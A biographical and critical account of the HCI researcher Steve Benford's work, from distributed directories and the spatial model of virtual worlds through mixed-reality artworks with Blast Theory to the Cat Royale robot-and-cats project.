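# Steve Benford: from computer networks at Nottingham to mixed reality and creative AI research

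## Network directories and shared virtual worlds, up to 1998

Steve Benford is a professor of computer science at the University of Nottingham who makes interactive experiences with artists and studies how people respond to them. He co-founded the university's Mixed Reality Laboratory, according to his staff profile, *Steve Benford*. He now directs Somabotics, a five-year fellowship programme on giving artificial intelligence a physical form, according to the programme's *People* page.

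Benford's field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Much of his early work concerned collaborative virtual environments, computer-generated spaces where people in different places meet and act together, usually seeing one another as graphical bodies, or avatars. Most of his later work concerns mixed reality. Milgram and Kishino introduced that term in *A Taxonomy of Mixed Reality Visual Displays* (1994), along with the virtuality continuum, which runs from a completely real environment to a completely virtual one. Mixed reality is everything between those two extremes. It includes augmented reality, where computer graphics add objects to a view of real surroundings, and augmented virtuality, where pieces of the real world are added to a synthetic scene. Later usage is often broader, covering all experiences that combine physical and digital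 worlds, including full virtual reality.

### A directory for the world's networks

Benford already held an honours BSc when he submitted his doctoral thesis at Nottingham in October 1988, supervised by Hugh Smith. In *Research into the Design of Distributed Directory Services* (Benford, 1988), he set out to design a database, spread over many computers, in which people and programs could look up the information they needed to communicate. It would work like a telephone book, except that programs could also use it (a mail system could turn a name into an address, for example) and no single organisation would hold all of it. Electronic mail users had wanted such a service for some time. Several nameservers existed, including BIND, the Berkeley server for internet names, but Benford thought they did little to help people manage the information they held.

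In the same years, the standards body ISO and the telecommunications committee CCITT were drafting X.500, a joint standard for directories, and Benford followed the drafts as they changed. X.500 arranges entries in a tree, with countries near the root, then organisations, departments and people. The path down to an entry gives it a unique name. Benford used himself as the sample entry in his thesis, with the title "research student" and the password "bananas". Each server holds part of the tree. A server that cannot answer a request either forwards it to another server and relays the reply, or sends back the address of a server to try next.

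He criticised the 1988 standard for being fundamentally a "read only service". It had no common rules on who could see or change an entry, and no standard way to copy information between servers or to define new kinds of entry while the system was running. The thesis supplied models for these. Access lists, attached to entries and to the facts inside them, controlled who could read or change what. Rules about the contents of entries applied only within a chosen branch of the directory tree, so Britain could define what a mailing list must contain while Nottingham's computer science department used a different definition. Where two definitions shared a name, the directory would apply the more local one. Other models covered copying between clusters of servers and updating each server's record of which servers held what. He also spent a substantial part of the research building a working prototype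 on Ingres, a relational database system.

It is harder to say how much of this reached X.500. Benford and a colleague from the West German institute GMD made several contributions on access control to a meeting of the standards committees at Egham, and he offered the thesis's conclusions as possible input to the committees' next study period, 1988 to 1992. An enhanced revision of the standard followed in 1993, as Chadwick notes in *Important Lessons Derived from X.500 Case Studies*, but Benford's offer does not show that the committees adopted his conclusions.

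He continued to work on directories for at least a year after his doctorate. *Minutes of Meeting on 23rd October, 1989* (Barker, 1990) lists him among those present at the UK academic community's directory group. In an interview for a university blog, *Steve Benford* (Jennings, 2016), he recalled a department of "just six of us in a Portakabin", a prefabricated hut, with nobody else around to stop their mischief and great freedom to pursue unusual agendas. At the time of the interview he was in what he called his 27th year at Nottingham, a count that starts in about 1989 and presumably leaves out his time as a student.

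### The spatial model

By 1993 Benford had moved from helping people find one another on a network to studying how they might behave once they met there. *A Spatial Model of Interaction in Large Virtual Environments* (Benford and Fahlén, 1993), written with Lennart Fahlén of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science in Stockholm, addressed crowding in shared virtual spaces. Three people in a virtual room can all hear one another, but with fifty the system needs a way to determine who hears whom.

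Conferencing systems of the time used floor control, in which a chairperson, advance reservations, or a token determined who could speak. Benford and Fahlén thought this too rigid for a spatial setting and compared it to gagging everyone at a meeting and removing the gags at specific times. The comparison is a little unfair, since people do manage to hold chaired meetings, and they offered no experiment to support it. They planned to begin with free mingling and add formal mechanisms later if a group needed them.

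In the spatial model, every interaction takes place through a medium, such as sound, graphics or text. Every object, whether a person or a tool, has an aura in each medium, a region of space that bounds its presence. Two objects can interact in a medium only once their auras in that medium touch. A person's visual aura may be larger than their audio aura, in which case others see them coming before they can hear them.

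Auras limit how many connections a virtual world has to maintain. Five objects make ten possible pairs, but a thousand make 499,500, and no computer of the period could keep every pair in contact. The system detects when auras overlap and connects only those objects. This reduces the number of connections only when people spread out. If all thousand objects are in one spot, the system has to connect every pair.

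Once two auras have met, the objects themselves settle how much notice each takes of the other. Focus is the region to which an object directs its attention. Nimbus is the region in which it makes itself noticeable. Benford and Fahlén combined them into a measure of awareness:

A's awareness of B in medium M = f(A's focus on B in M, B's nimbus on A in M)

They left the function f to the designer of each application, but the listener and the speaker each control one of its two inputs.

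Their simplest worked example was text conferencing, which the Nottingham group was prototyping in a system called CyCo (Cyberspace for Cooperation). Rooms in the example are flat maps, and focus and nimbus are segments of a circle that a person shifts by moving or turning. If person B is inside person A's focus and A is inside B's nimbus, A is fully aware of B and receives B's messages. If neither condition holds, A is unaware of B and sees nothing. If only one holds, A is semi-aware and sees a notice that B is speaking nearby, but not the words. This middle state, which a simple on-off channel could not reproduce, gives A a reason to turn round.

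Awareness can be unequal because what B receives from A depends on B's focus and A's nimbus, neither of which entered the calculation above. Suppose A is reading everything B writes, while B has a narrow focus that misses A. If A's nimbus reaches B, B learns only that A is speaking. If it falls short, B does not know that A is speaking, and A is in effect an unnoticed listener. Benford and Fahlén wanted a balance of power between speakers and listeners, and the scheme gives each side some control, but it does not guarantee that attention will be returned.

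People would rarely have to think about aura, focus and nimbus, since these follow the body as it moves and turns. For interactions beyond mingling, the model has adapters, which are objects that enlarge, shrink or reshape the three regions. Picking up a virtual microphone extends a speaker's audio aura and nimbus. Sitting down at a virtual table combines the regions of everyone seated there into a common space where they can talk semi-privately.

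The Stockholm institute was trying out the model in DIVE, a multi-user virtual reality system. A dedicated program detected collisions between invisible spheres around the users and notified the other programs. A user who walked up to a whiteboard automatically received a pen. A podium carried one speaker's voice across a lecture hall, but audience members could not answer individually without special provision.

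Some of the directory research continued in the work on virtual worlds. In distributed systems of the time, programs found services through a trader, a registry that responded to queries much as a directory does. Benford and Fahlén proposed a trader that would also notify an object, without being queried, when services came within range as the object moved. In 1993 they had no user results, and said that the prototypes still needed extension and proper evaluation.

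### MASSIVE and its trials

Chris Greenhalgh built the first full implementation, MASSIVE, with Benford at Nottingham. *MASSIVE* (Greenhalgh and Benford, 1995) described a teleconferencing system of virtual worlds linked by portals, in which people met through any combination of graphics, sound and text that their equipment allowed. Someone on a plain text terminal could share a virtual room with the user of an expensive graphics workstation. The default bodies showed what their users could do, so a user with sound had ears, a user with an ordinary screen had a single eye, and a text user had a letter T embossed on the head.

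MASSIVE calculated awareness by multiplying focus and nimbus values between 0 and 1, so either party could reduce awareness to zero, whatever the other's value. Awareness determined the volume of sound and how much of a text message appeared. Below 0.2, the reader saw nothing. As awareness rose, the reader saw first that a person was present, then that they had said something, then their words in brackets, and above 0.8 their words in full. For example, a focus of 0.9 and a nimbus of 0.5 gave an awareness of 0.45, at which the reader learned that the other person had said something but not what. Users could also switch between a normal cone of attention, a narrow one for private talk and a sphere covering all directions.

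The MASSIVE trials were small. Six people held their weekly laboratory meeting in the system for half an hour over a single segment of Ethernet, the standard local network. Another six, at Nottingham, Lancaster and Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, met for an hour and a half over SuperJANET, the wide area network linking British universities. A companion paper, Greenhalgh and Benford's *Virtual Reality Tele-conferencing* (1995), describes the same laboratory meeting alongside a different long-distance one, with eight people at five sites in Britain, Germany and Sweden. The evidence from all three meetings consists of video recordings and participants' own notes. The laboratory group included MASSIVE's developer and four people who had helped with demonstrations. They had every reason to like the system, so their finding that the meetings were fun is less credible than the faults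 they reported.

Users had many problems. The screen showed a field of view 64 degrees wide, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary sight, and the laboratory group had trouble even standing in a circle. People fell backwards into the portals they had just come out of. Sound broke up at times, and speakers were unsure whether anyone had heard them, partly because the avatars did not show precisely where their users were looking. Some users left their avatars unattended while they dealt with something in the real room, and one appeared to ignore a person who was addressing them directly. Text users walked straight through other people, whereas graphics users kept their distance. Greenhalgh and Benford could not tell whether graphics users did this out of politeness or just because they needed to step back to see properly.

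The faults are problems for the spatial model as well as for the equipment. Focus and nimbus are supposed to work through ordinary turning and looking, which were slow with a mouse and a narrow screen. The model also provides no way to tell whether a person is actually present behind the avatar.

No one had tried the system with a crowd, so Greenhalgh and Benford projected its network traffic from measurements of six users. For N users, each in contact with M others, they estimated the total in kilobytes per second as

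T = N(3.4M + 1.8)

On a fully loaded 10-megabit Ethernet this allows about 20 people who are all aware of one another, or about 80 in groups of five. A 150-megabit connection would allow just over 70, or about 1,200 in groups of five. These figures show the gain from aura. Traffic grows with the square of the number of users when everyone is in contact, but only in proportion to that number when group size stays fixed. The calculation leaves out digital audio, although the system's trials had shown how much people depended on sound.

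In *Introducing Third Party Objects into the Spatial Model of Interaction*, Benford and Greenhalgh (1997) conceded that their original model had no general way to represent context, such as a room inside a building or a crowd around a stage, and that handling awareness pair by pair would still overload a system meant for hundreds or thousands of people. To address these limits, they built third party objects into a successor system called MASSIVE-2. These independent objects could change the awareness between other objects or replace many of them with a summary. In one demonstration, people played the computer tennis game Pong before an audience. From outside, each block of spectators appeared as a single body that grew with its membership and gave off a muffled rumble.

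Holderness (1997), in *It's going to be Massive*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, collected forecasts from Greenhalgh, from the retired Loughborough researcher Brian Shackel and from Ron Rogerson, who worked on university networking. They closely agreed that within two years virtual conferencing would be the normal way for postgraduates in the field to communicate, that it might be widespread among postgraduates in general within five to ten years, and that it would reach undergraduate teaching after that.

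Some of the same people also expressed doubts in the article. Shackel was reminded of electronic journals, whose supporters had expected a revolution within four years but were only just getting close after fifteen. Greenhalgh did not expect virtual attendance to replace real attendance on normal undergraduate courses for at least ten or twenty years, and wondered whether anyone would notice if a student sent a program to shuffle about and mutter in their place. An unnamed college administrator suspected that some people liked the idea because it would move students out of decaying Victorian buildings and into their own decaying Victorian bedsits. There were also technical limits, as MASSIVE would not run over an ordinary phone line. Rogerson argued for avatars over video on the technical grounds that they used spare computing power on the desk and put less load on the network, but he allowed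 that this advantage might be temporary.

Benford himself gave no dates there, but he expected that interfaces for future postgraduates, who were then just starting secondary school, would probably have to look like gaming machines. He argued that people learn in larger groups than the four or five that text conferencing could support, and that existing technology gave them no way to get together for "a natter over coffee". He stressed that MASSIVE was funded as research and not on a cost-benefit basis.

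### Joining a physical room to a virtual one

*Understanding and Constructing Shared Spaces with Mixed-Reality Boundaries* (Benford, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 1998) argued that to make sense of what someone does in a virtual world, others need to know something about that person's physical surroundings. Designers of collaborative virtual environments had tended to assume that people leave the physical world behind when they enter a virtual one. The trouble with avatars whose owners were absent was one sign of this more general mistake.

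A poetry event in November 1996 had made this clear. At a Nottingham media arts festival, four hip-hop poets performed in a theatre, wearing motion trackers that moved the head and hands of an avatar on a virtual stage. Up to ten people at a time attended online as angels, from workstations in a nearby café. The angels mostly ignored the poets. They left their seats within seconds, talked over the verse and sometimes wandered across the stage, but the poets carried on performing.

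Benford and colleagues put much of the blame on the layout. The theatre audience saw the virtual world on a screen to the side of and behind the poet, through a viewpoint that kept moving, so a poet could not turn and point at a particular angel. The angels could see neither the physical poet nor the theatre audience, whose reactions might have shamed them into silence. Benford and colleagues acknowledged that the technology was new to everyone and that the angels may have preferred chatting to poetry, but noted that the angels had paid to attend a recital and behaved quite unlike the audience in the seats. There is too little evidence from one evening to separate these causes.

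Benford and colleagues proposed the mixed-reality boundary, which connects a physical space and a virtual space placed side by side. Milgram and Kishino, by contrast, had been concerned with laying virtual objects over a physical scene in a single display. A projector shows the virtual space on a wall of the physical room, a camera in that room sends live video to a surface in the virtual space, and a sound link lets the two groups talk. Designers could decide how transparent the boundary should be, whether it should treat sound and vision alike, and whether people on both sides should see equally well. After the poetry event, Benford and colleagues advised caution with one-way boundaries. They also asked whether left and right should match across the boundary, so that a person in one space could point at somebody in the other.

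They demonstrated the idea with the Internet Foyer, which joined an organisation's reception area to a three-dimensional picture of its website. Web pages appeared as spheres connected by arrows, and simple figures moved between them to show which pages people were reading in ordinary browsers. Visitors to the building saw this projected on the wall, while people inside the virtual foyer saw the lobby through a video window and could speak to anyone standing there. The two groups could interact only by talking, and neither could dim or close the window for privacy.

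## The Mixed Reality Laboratory and work with artists, 1999 to 2019

In September 1998 Benford's group staged Out of This World, a show set in a virtual world, for a theatre audience at the Green Room in Manchester, and asked people afterwards what they thought of it. The show was an experiment in inhabited television, in which some members of the public take part in a programme inside a collaborative virtual environment while others watch a live broadcast from it. Illuminations Television, the production company that made the show with Nottingham and British Telecom, promised in a statement, *Out Of This World* (1998), that game shows would never be the same again. Two teams raced across an alien planet, flipping frogs and harvesting hanging fish, and at the end the audience voted on which of the losers should survive.

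The show worked by the standards of the earlier trials. *Evaluating Out Of This World* (Benford, Bowers and colleagues, 1999) credited software that moved the participants from one phase of the show to the next and kept up the pace. Some viewers complained that the shots changed too quickly, so the director slowed the cutting overnight and nobody raised it again. Viewers assumed they were watching television and judged the show accordingly. They could not warm to characters who had no facial expressions or history. One objected to the division of the teams by sex. Another wondered why a technology with the potential for openness was used to copy something as closed as a game show. A third said, "The subject matter was simplistic but the technology was interesting."

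Benford and colleagues defended the game show as a way of comparing the result with an earlier experiment, but they agreed with the critics about the format and recommended involving scriptwriters sooner. They also recorded frequent laughter and applause, which Benford did not mention when he recalled the event in a conversation that the artists' group Blast Theory published to mark twenty years of working with his laboratory. He remembered "incredible hostility" to the show's content and said the audience had been quite right. He said computer scientists are used to harsh written reviews but very rarely have to hear criticism from an audience in person.

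### The laboratory

Nottingham set up the Mixed Reality Laboratory the following year with £1.2 million from a research equipment scheme, according to the University of Nottingham's *Mixed Reality Laboratory* page, and spent a further £1 million on its facilities in 2005. The laboratory brought together computer scientists, psychologists, sociologists, engineers, architects and artists, and grew to more than fifty staff and doctoral students. Between 2000 and 2007 it led Equator, a programme with eight partners on how physical and digital interaction fit together in everyday life. EPSRC, the UK's research council for engineering and physical sciences, provided the £10 million for Equator. The laboratory then led the creation of Horizon, a research institute and doctoral training centre for the digital economy, with £19 million from the UK research councils.

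Benford's interests also moved away from self-contained virtual worlds. He told Jennings that his laboratory wanted to connect computing more closely to materials, objects and the human body, whereas many people in the 1980s had expected to be living in cyberspace by the next century.

### Desert Rain

Benford met Blast Theory while the group was at Nottingham Trent University, trying out projection onto water spray. Matt Adams, one of its artists, had never been inside a computer science laboratory, and the group's five members shared a single computer. Benford let Adams and his colleague Ju Row Farr explore the laboratory's virtual world for an hour. By its twentieth anniversary, the partnership had led to twelve artworks, according to Blast Theory.

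The first was Desert Rain, a piece about the 1991 Gulf War that toured more than ten cities between 1999 and 2006. *From Interaction to Trajectories*, by Benford, Koleva and colleagues, describes how it worked. Six people at a time heard a military-style briefing, put on plastic anoraks and went into separate fabric cubicles. Each stood on a footpad and shifted their weight to steer through a virtual world shown on a curtain of falling water. They talked over an audio link as they searched for six "targets", people with different views of the war, among them soldiers, journalists and people who had watched it on television. When a player found a target, an actor stepped out through the water and handed over a swipe card. Later the players walked through the curtain, climbed a corridor covered in sand and reached a replica motel room, where the cards played recorded interviews with the targets.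 Some time after going home, they would find a small box of sand in a coat pocket.

The rain curtain was a mixed-reality boundary that people could physically cross, unlike the previous year's wall projections. But the technology mattered less to Benford than its place in something much larger. He called the piece a game changer for its scale and staging, and said he had found it hard to understand what it was about. To Adams, it was about the contrast between talk of precision weapons and the number of people they killed, which nobody knew to the nearest 10,000.

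A behind-the-scenes study of the show found that its apparent freedom took a lot of work by performers and technicians. They watched the players, nudged them along or held them back to keep to a 45-minute schedule, and discouraged chatter when the six regrouped because it would have broken the tension. Benford's group called this work orchestration and returned to it in nearly everything they later wrote about performance.

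### Seams and ambiguity

In Can You See Me Now? (2001), performers carrying GPS receivers ran through the streets of a city. Members of the public played online in a virtual model of the same streets, where the runners appeared as moving figures and tried to catch the players. The idea came from simple tests in which someone walked around the centre of Nottingham while the others checked whether a map could track their position.

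The system often got runners' positions wrong. It might move a runner to a street 200 metres away in a split second and move him back five minutes later. Adams found that a performer with a walkie-talkie could pretend to be wherever the system had put him, and that players often overlooked the evidence that the technology was broken. In his experience, however, people overlook such faults only if a technically complex show works well enough to be credible.

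Benford's group used the work to develop the idea of seams, the places where technologies meet or fail to meet. They took the idea from the computer scientist Matthew Chalmers, who had argued that designers should not always try to hide seams. Designers can also manage them, show them to users or make them part of the game. Adams suggested the bars on a mobile phone as a familiar example, since they show the state of a connection that the manufacturer would prefer people never to think about.

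Gaver, Beaver and Benford (2003) argued in *Ambiguity as a resource for design* that uncertainty about meaning, which HCI had traditionally treated as a fault, could be useful. They distinguished ambiguity of information, context and relationship. A blurred or incomplete display is ambiguous in its information. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal presented as a sculpture, is ambiguous in its context because it belongs to both plumbing and art. Ambiguity of relationship arises when people are unsure how they should respond to a thing. The argument was conceptual and drew its illustrations from art, so it shows that ambiguity can hold people's interest but not how often it merely confuses them.

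### Uncle Roy and the theory of trajectories

Uncle Roy All Around You (2003) was a game played on city streets with a good deal of ambiguity. Players bought a ticket for an hour, handed over their phones, money and other possessions, and went out with a handheld computer to look for a man called Uncle Roy. The clues were vague, and some suggested that passers-by were part of the game. Online players in a virtual copy of the city could follow a street player's progress and send advice. The trail led to a postcard in a bicycle's saddlebag, then an office, and finally a car, where an actor asked the player to make a promise to a stranger. Adams explained that the promise was to look out for that person for the next year.

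There was only one office and one car, which could not be copied like rooms in a virtual world. The crew had to speed some players up and slow others down so that no two arrived together. They also watched anyone who wandered too far from the expected routes, because bystanders did not know a performance was going on.

Benford has said that if he had to teach trajectories from a single example, he would pick this one. A trajectory is a participant's journey through an experience that spans physical and digital settings. Benford and colleagues set out the idea in 2009, looking back over Desert Rain, Uncle Roy and two other works. One was Fairground: Thrill Laboratory (2006), which put sensors and cameras on people riding fairground rides and showed the results to spectators. The other was Day of the Figurines (2006), a text-message game that spread one fictional day over 24 real days.

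They described each journey as running through space, time, roles and interfaces at once. In Desert Rain, the space is partly a building and partly a virtual desert. Time includes the story's clock and the venue's schedule. Roles change as a person goes from onlooker to player, and the interfaces include the footpad, the water and the swipe card. They contrasted these journeys with the web, where a click takes someone between pages almost instantly, because walking takes time and the stretches in between become part of the experience.

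The artist plans an ideal route, called the canonical trajectory, and the route a person takes is the participant trajectory. The two diverge whenever people make choices, and orchestration brings them back together, or at least keeps them acceptably close. Day of the Figurines, which more than 750 people played in Berlin, Singapore and the UK, shows why this is hard over a long period. Most played intermittently, some were absent for days, and a player who switched a phone back on might receive a flood of old messages. Others complained of being ignored by people who had been away from the game.

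Designers using the framework pay particular attention to transitions, the points where a journey is most likely to break down. These include starting, handing over equipment, entering or leaving a virtual world, returning after an absence and losing a network signal. The framework also covers how journeys meet. As two trajectories approach, the people on them should become more aware of each other, much as in the spatial model of 1993. Here, though, they may approach in story time or in role as well as in space. Sometimes a designer has to steer people apart, as at Uncle Roy's car.

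The theory changed how Benford defined his field. He told Adams that he still teaches Milgram and Kishino's range from real to virtual, but partway through the course he asks students to throw it away and think instead about journeys in and out of the digital.

### Deliberate discomfort

Blast Theory made Ulrike and Eamon Compliant, a work that could make participants uncomfortable, for the 2009 Venice Biennale. *Uncomfortable Interactions* (Benford, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2012) describes it in detail. Each participant chose to be Ulrike Meinhof, of the West German Red Army Faction, or Eamon Collins, of the IRA, and then walked alone through Venice, listening to recorded phone calls about that person's life up to their death. The calls also included orders, such as to stop halfway across a bridge and put a hand to their head once they had spotted certain church towers. The order suggested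 that somebody was watching.

In a dirty alley by a canal, participants received a call asking them for one last commitment. Those who agreed went on to an abandoned church, where a performer questioned them about terrorism and asked whether they could imagine fighting if people were killing their neighbours. On the way out, they could watch the next person's interview through a one-way mirror and realise that someone had probably watched theirs.

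Benford and colleagues discussed this alongside Breathless, a swing that a person controlled by breathing through a gas mask fitted with sensors. Breathing in pulled the swing back and breathing out pushed it forward, but it went higher only if the breaths matched its natural rhythm of about twelve cycles a minute. Fifty people tried it in one evening. Each first watched a stranger ride, then rode, then controlled the swing for the next rider.

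From these and other works they identified four kinds of discomfort. Visceral discomfort is physical, like the heat and rubbery smell of the mask. Cultural discomfort comes from dark subjects and associations. The third kind comes from having too little control, or too much control over somebody else. The fourth comes from distorted intimacy, which could be isolation, closeness to strangers or voyeurism. The discomfort was meant to entertain, give insight or create a bond between people who had been through the same thing. It was supposed to be brief, with a build-up before it and time to recover and reflect afterwards, following the structure of a five-act play.

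They spent a good part of the paper on the ethical difficulty. Their main test was whether participants, knowing what they knew afterwards, would still have chosen to take part. They also appealed to people's right to choose discomfort for themselves, but were reluctant to rely on consent alone. Full informed consent is hard to combine with surprise, so they proposed that advertising, age ratings, ticketing and the venue's reputation should establish an unwritten contract about what might happen. They argued that breaches of privacy should mostly stay among people who were inside the performance. *Uncomfortable User Experience*, a later, shorter version of the argument, added that none of this amounted to a blanket justification and that designers had to weigh each work separately.

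Withdrawal is the weakest part of the case. The performance offered participants several chances to stop, but Benford and colleagues acknowledged that those offers also raised the suspense. Anyone who refused at the canal received a final call expressing disappointment that they had not taken responsibility for their actions. *Uncomfortable User Experience* reported that nearly everyone carried on, but because the performance was about compliance, this is poor evidence that they were content to. The hindsight test has a similar problem, because a designer can only guess the answer until the first participants have been through the experience. Neither article reported a follow-up that asked them.

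### A method, and whether its findings travel

Benford, Adams and colleagues (2013) named the way of working behind these projects in *Performance-Led Research in the Wild*. Artists lead the making of a new performance with support from HCI researchers, who then study it in front of the public in galleries, at festivals or on city streets. The method combines practice, studies and theory, and the paper traces nine relationships among these activities over fifteen years of projects. Desert Rain is a simple example. The artists and programmers built it, observers watched the crew run it, and the idea of orchestration came from those observations. All three of Blast Theory's artists were among the paper's twelve authors.

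Artists and researchers wanted different things from a show. Adams came from theatre, where a piece succeeded if the audience loved it on the night. It took him three or four years to get used to colleagues who saw a successful show as a step towards a strong research paper. Benford gave three reasons for working with artists despite the complications: his group cared about culture and wanted to help make it, artists' ideas made the research more inventive, and theatre was a quick way to try technology on the public.

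The theory of trajectories came from four works that Benford's laboratory had helped to make and study. Three of them were by Blast Theory, so what looks like a general feature of interactive experience could just be that group's style.

In reply, Benford and colleagues offered trajectories as "sensitizing concepts" rather than a general law. The term comes from the sociologist Herbert Blumer and describes ideas that guide where a researcher looks without predicting what is there. They also proposed trying the framework in museums and amusement parks, and perhaps in schools, homes and workplaces. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory very hard to prove wrong, because a work that did not fit would only show that the concept was unhelpful in that case. The better test is whether people with no stake in the original works find the framework useful.

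For *A Survey of the Trajectories Conceptual Framework*, Velt, Benford and Reeves searched four databases in 2016 and found 263 publications that cited the framework's three founding texts. Only 60 engaged with it seriously, but 46 of those had none of its originators as an author, which shows that the idea had spread beyond Nottingham. In overlapping counts, 31 papers used the framework to place their work in the literature, 28 to describe or analyse an experience, and 15 to suggest future designs. Only nine clearly used it to design something, though Velt and colleagues thought there might be a few more, since papers do not always explain how a design came about. The survey did not test whether the framework made the designs any better.

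After teaching the concept of trajectories to professional designers, Benford (2013) wrote that he had begun to glimpse for the first time how trajectories might be used in practice, and that this required at least two days of the designers' time.

### Posts and honours

For much of this period Benford was Professor of Collaborative Computing. He later became the Dunford Professor of Computer Science, the title on his staff profile. Around 2010 he was head of the School of Computer Science, according to a biography from the Transmediale festival in Berlin. He directed the Horizon doctoral training centre and the university's Smart Products beacon, one of its flagship research programmes. In 2012 he was the BBC's first visiting professor, and he was also a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. When Jennings interviewed him in 2016, he held an EPSRC Dream Fellowship.

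His honours came from both the arts and computing. His author profile on a university blog lists the 2003 Prix Ars Electronica for interactive art, a 2007 Nokia Mindtrek award for applications of ubiquitous computing, and four BAFTA nominations. It also lists best paper awards in 2005, 2009, 2011 and 2012 at CHI, the main HCI conference, run by the Association for Computing Machinery. *Uncomfortable Interactions* won the 2012 award, which placed it in the top one per cent of submissions.

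Benford wrote *Performing Mixed Reality* (MIT Press, 2011) with Gabriella Giannachi, a performance scholar at Exeter. The book combined accounts of the artworks with interviews with practitioners, and expanded the trajectories framework, explicitly presenting it as a theory. The CHI Academy, which honours people for substantial contributions to HCI, elected him in 2012.

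## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub and Cat Royale, 2020 to 2024

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) opened in September 2020 with researchers from the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and from King's College London. UKRI is the national funding body to which EPSRC belongs. According to the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* page, the hub was the centre of a £33 million programme and worked with six research groups, or nodes, with Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence, as lead researcher. Schneiders's *Selected projects* gives the hub's own grant as £14,069,722. An autonomous system gathers information about its surroundings, learns, adapts and makes decisions with little or no human control, as Horizon's *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* explained at the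 launch. Examples include driverless cars, drones, robots and some software.

The hub wanted such systems to be "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". A system is trustworthy if people would be right to rely on it, and trusted if they do. People may distrust a safe driverless bus, or trust a home camera that leaks their pictures. The Mixed Reality Laboratory's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* page proposed judging trustworthiness by both formal assurance and certification and the more subjective views of users, industry and the public. Public opinion is an imperfect measure of trustworthiness, though, because a popular system can still be dangerous.

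Riley's *AI and the Arts (Featuring Blast Theory)*, a 2023 episode of the hub's own podcast, listed Benford as "TAS Creative Lead". The hub ran a Creative Programme, in which artists made new work to interest the public and the media in autonomous systems. Blast Theory were its ambassadors and had to make a flagship piece for it. Benford led the design and programming of the robot arm at the centre of that piece, according to the University of Nottingham's *Are cats and AI the puurrrrfect partnership?* (2023). He said on the podcast that the hub's programme was very much about embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical form that senses and acts on its surroundings, and that he was not sure a computer could play chess until it could come round to his house with a box and set out the pieces.

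### A utopia for three cats

The robot work grew out of sessions with Nottingham's Cobot Maker Space, a facility for collaborative robots, which are built to work close to people. Blast Theory had first considered generative AI, but the artist Nick Tandavanitj said it was too ephemeral and abstract (Drury, Miles and colleagues, 2024, *Workshop Report 2*). The idea of working with cats came roughly nine months into the project.

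In February 2023, Blast Theory asked, "Would you let a robot care for your pet?" The cats in Cat Royale stood in for anyone a viewer might love, and the artists promised them a utopia, a word they meant to be ambiguous. The team tried to give the cats the best stay it could, but Benford pointed out that calling a place a utopia makes everyone ask in what ways it is not one. The artists liked that cats are cute but aloof and famous on the internet, and cats are also a convenient size.

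Ghostbuster, a four-year-old Siamese, and his offspring Pumpkin and Clover, both three, already knew one another and looked different enough for a computer to tell them apart. Their owner moved into the artists' studio with them for 17 days, using the first five to settle in. For the next 12 days, in the spring of 2023, the cats spent two three-hour sessions a day in a room the team had built for them. The room had carpet on every surface, high perches, walkways, dens, a floor-to-ceiling scratching post, a water fountain, and enough feeding stations and litter trays to prevent squabbles. Its design borrowed from Verner Panton's 1970s interiors, in colours that suited both the cats' eyesight and the cameras.

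The robot was a Kinova Gen3 lite, a small arm with a reach of 76 centimetres. It could lift only half a kilogram and moved at no more than 25 centimetres a second. The team chose it partly because it was too weak to do much harm. It picked up toys from four magnetic racks, using attachments the team had 3D-printed to fit its two-finger gripper. It could play more than 50 kinds of game, including dangling feathers, dragging a string, dropping balls down a tube, presenting a cardboard box and holding out a tray of treats.

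### Who decided what

At the start of each round of play, a computer vision system identified the cats and located them in the room. Volunteers had labelled 7,353 video clips to train it. Blast Theory had hoped it would also recognise happiness, but several vision specialists and the feline behaviour expert left for other work, and the finished system could not identify the cats' emotions from their faces.

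A program called the decision engine then proposed a game and a cat to play it. At first it chose largely at random, to find out what each cat liked. As scores came in, it increasingly chose games that had gone well with that cat. Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*, say that a proposal came about six minutes after the previous game ended, while other accounts describe a new game every ten minutes. The robot carried out more than 500 activities in 72 hours, or one about every eight and a half minutes, which fits either description once the length of a game is included.

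The lead artist accepted or rejected each of the engine's proposals. The artists rejected 226, because a game had come up too often, might jam the arm, needed a ball run that was already blocked, or would give a cat too many treats. They asked for a specific game 17 times, once because Clover was looking at the ball run. If all the other games came from accepted proposals, the artists rejected about three in ten proposals.

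Next, the robot operator started a sequence of movements that the team had programmed. The arm moved only while the operator held down a button, known as a dead man's switch. The operator could also use six on-screen sliders to move the joints one at a time and free a tangled toy. A separate emergency button cut the power.

After the game, the artists scored each cat on the Participation in Play scale, a tool from veterinary science. It runs from 0, for a cat that shows no interest or retreats, to 5, for one that plays enthusiastically and moves around the room. The score adjusted that cat's "happiness", a percentage shown to viewers, and went back to the decision engine. A cat welfare officer set each cat's starting percentage in the morning. Every 15 minutes she also rated each cat's stress from 1 (fully relaxed) to 7 (terrified), judging by signs such as its ears, tail and pupils. She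 could halt everything at any time.

So people made most of the decisions. The system identified and located each cat, recommended a game, and calculated the arm's path through a programmed sequence. People decided whether the game went ahead, when the arm started and stopped, and how happy the cat was. Their choices also affected what the engine learned, since it gathered less data about any game they kept rejecting. The "happiness" score didn't fully measure happiness, because a cat dozing contentedly on a perch would get zero.

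### Twelve days of play

On the ninth afternoon, the engine proposed "helicopter", a game played with a feathered propeller on a string, for Ghostbuster. Pumpkin pounced first. Ghostbuster watched for a while and joined in, Clover stayed in a den near the ceiling, and after about six minutes the robot put the toy back. Ghostbuster's happiness rose by 3 per cent. Schneiders and colleagues describe this as typical of several hundred games, and the helicopter became a favourite.

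Other rounds also ran into trouble. On the third day a feather boa caught on a pipe of the ball run. The operator released the switch before the pipe could break and fall on a cat, then freed the boa with the sliders. Someone later shortened the stick it hung from. On the tenth day Clover found she could overpower one of the robot's joints by pulling an orange bird from a particular angle. The joint dropped and the control screen showed an error, leaving the operator briefly powerless. Clover eventually got the bird off the robot and dragged it away, tipping over the water fountain. Benford, who called it "a bit of a Jurassic Park moment", said the operators had been debating whether to let go, because the toy might spring back and hit a cat.

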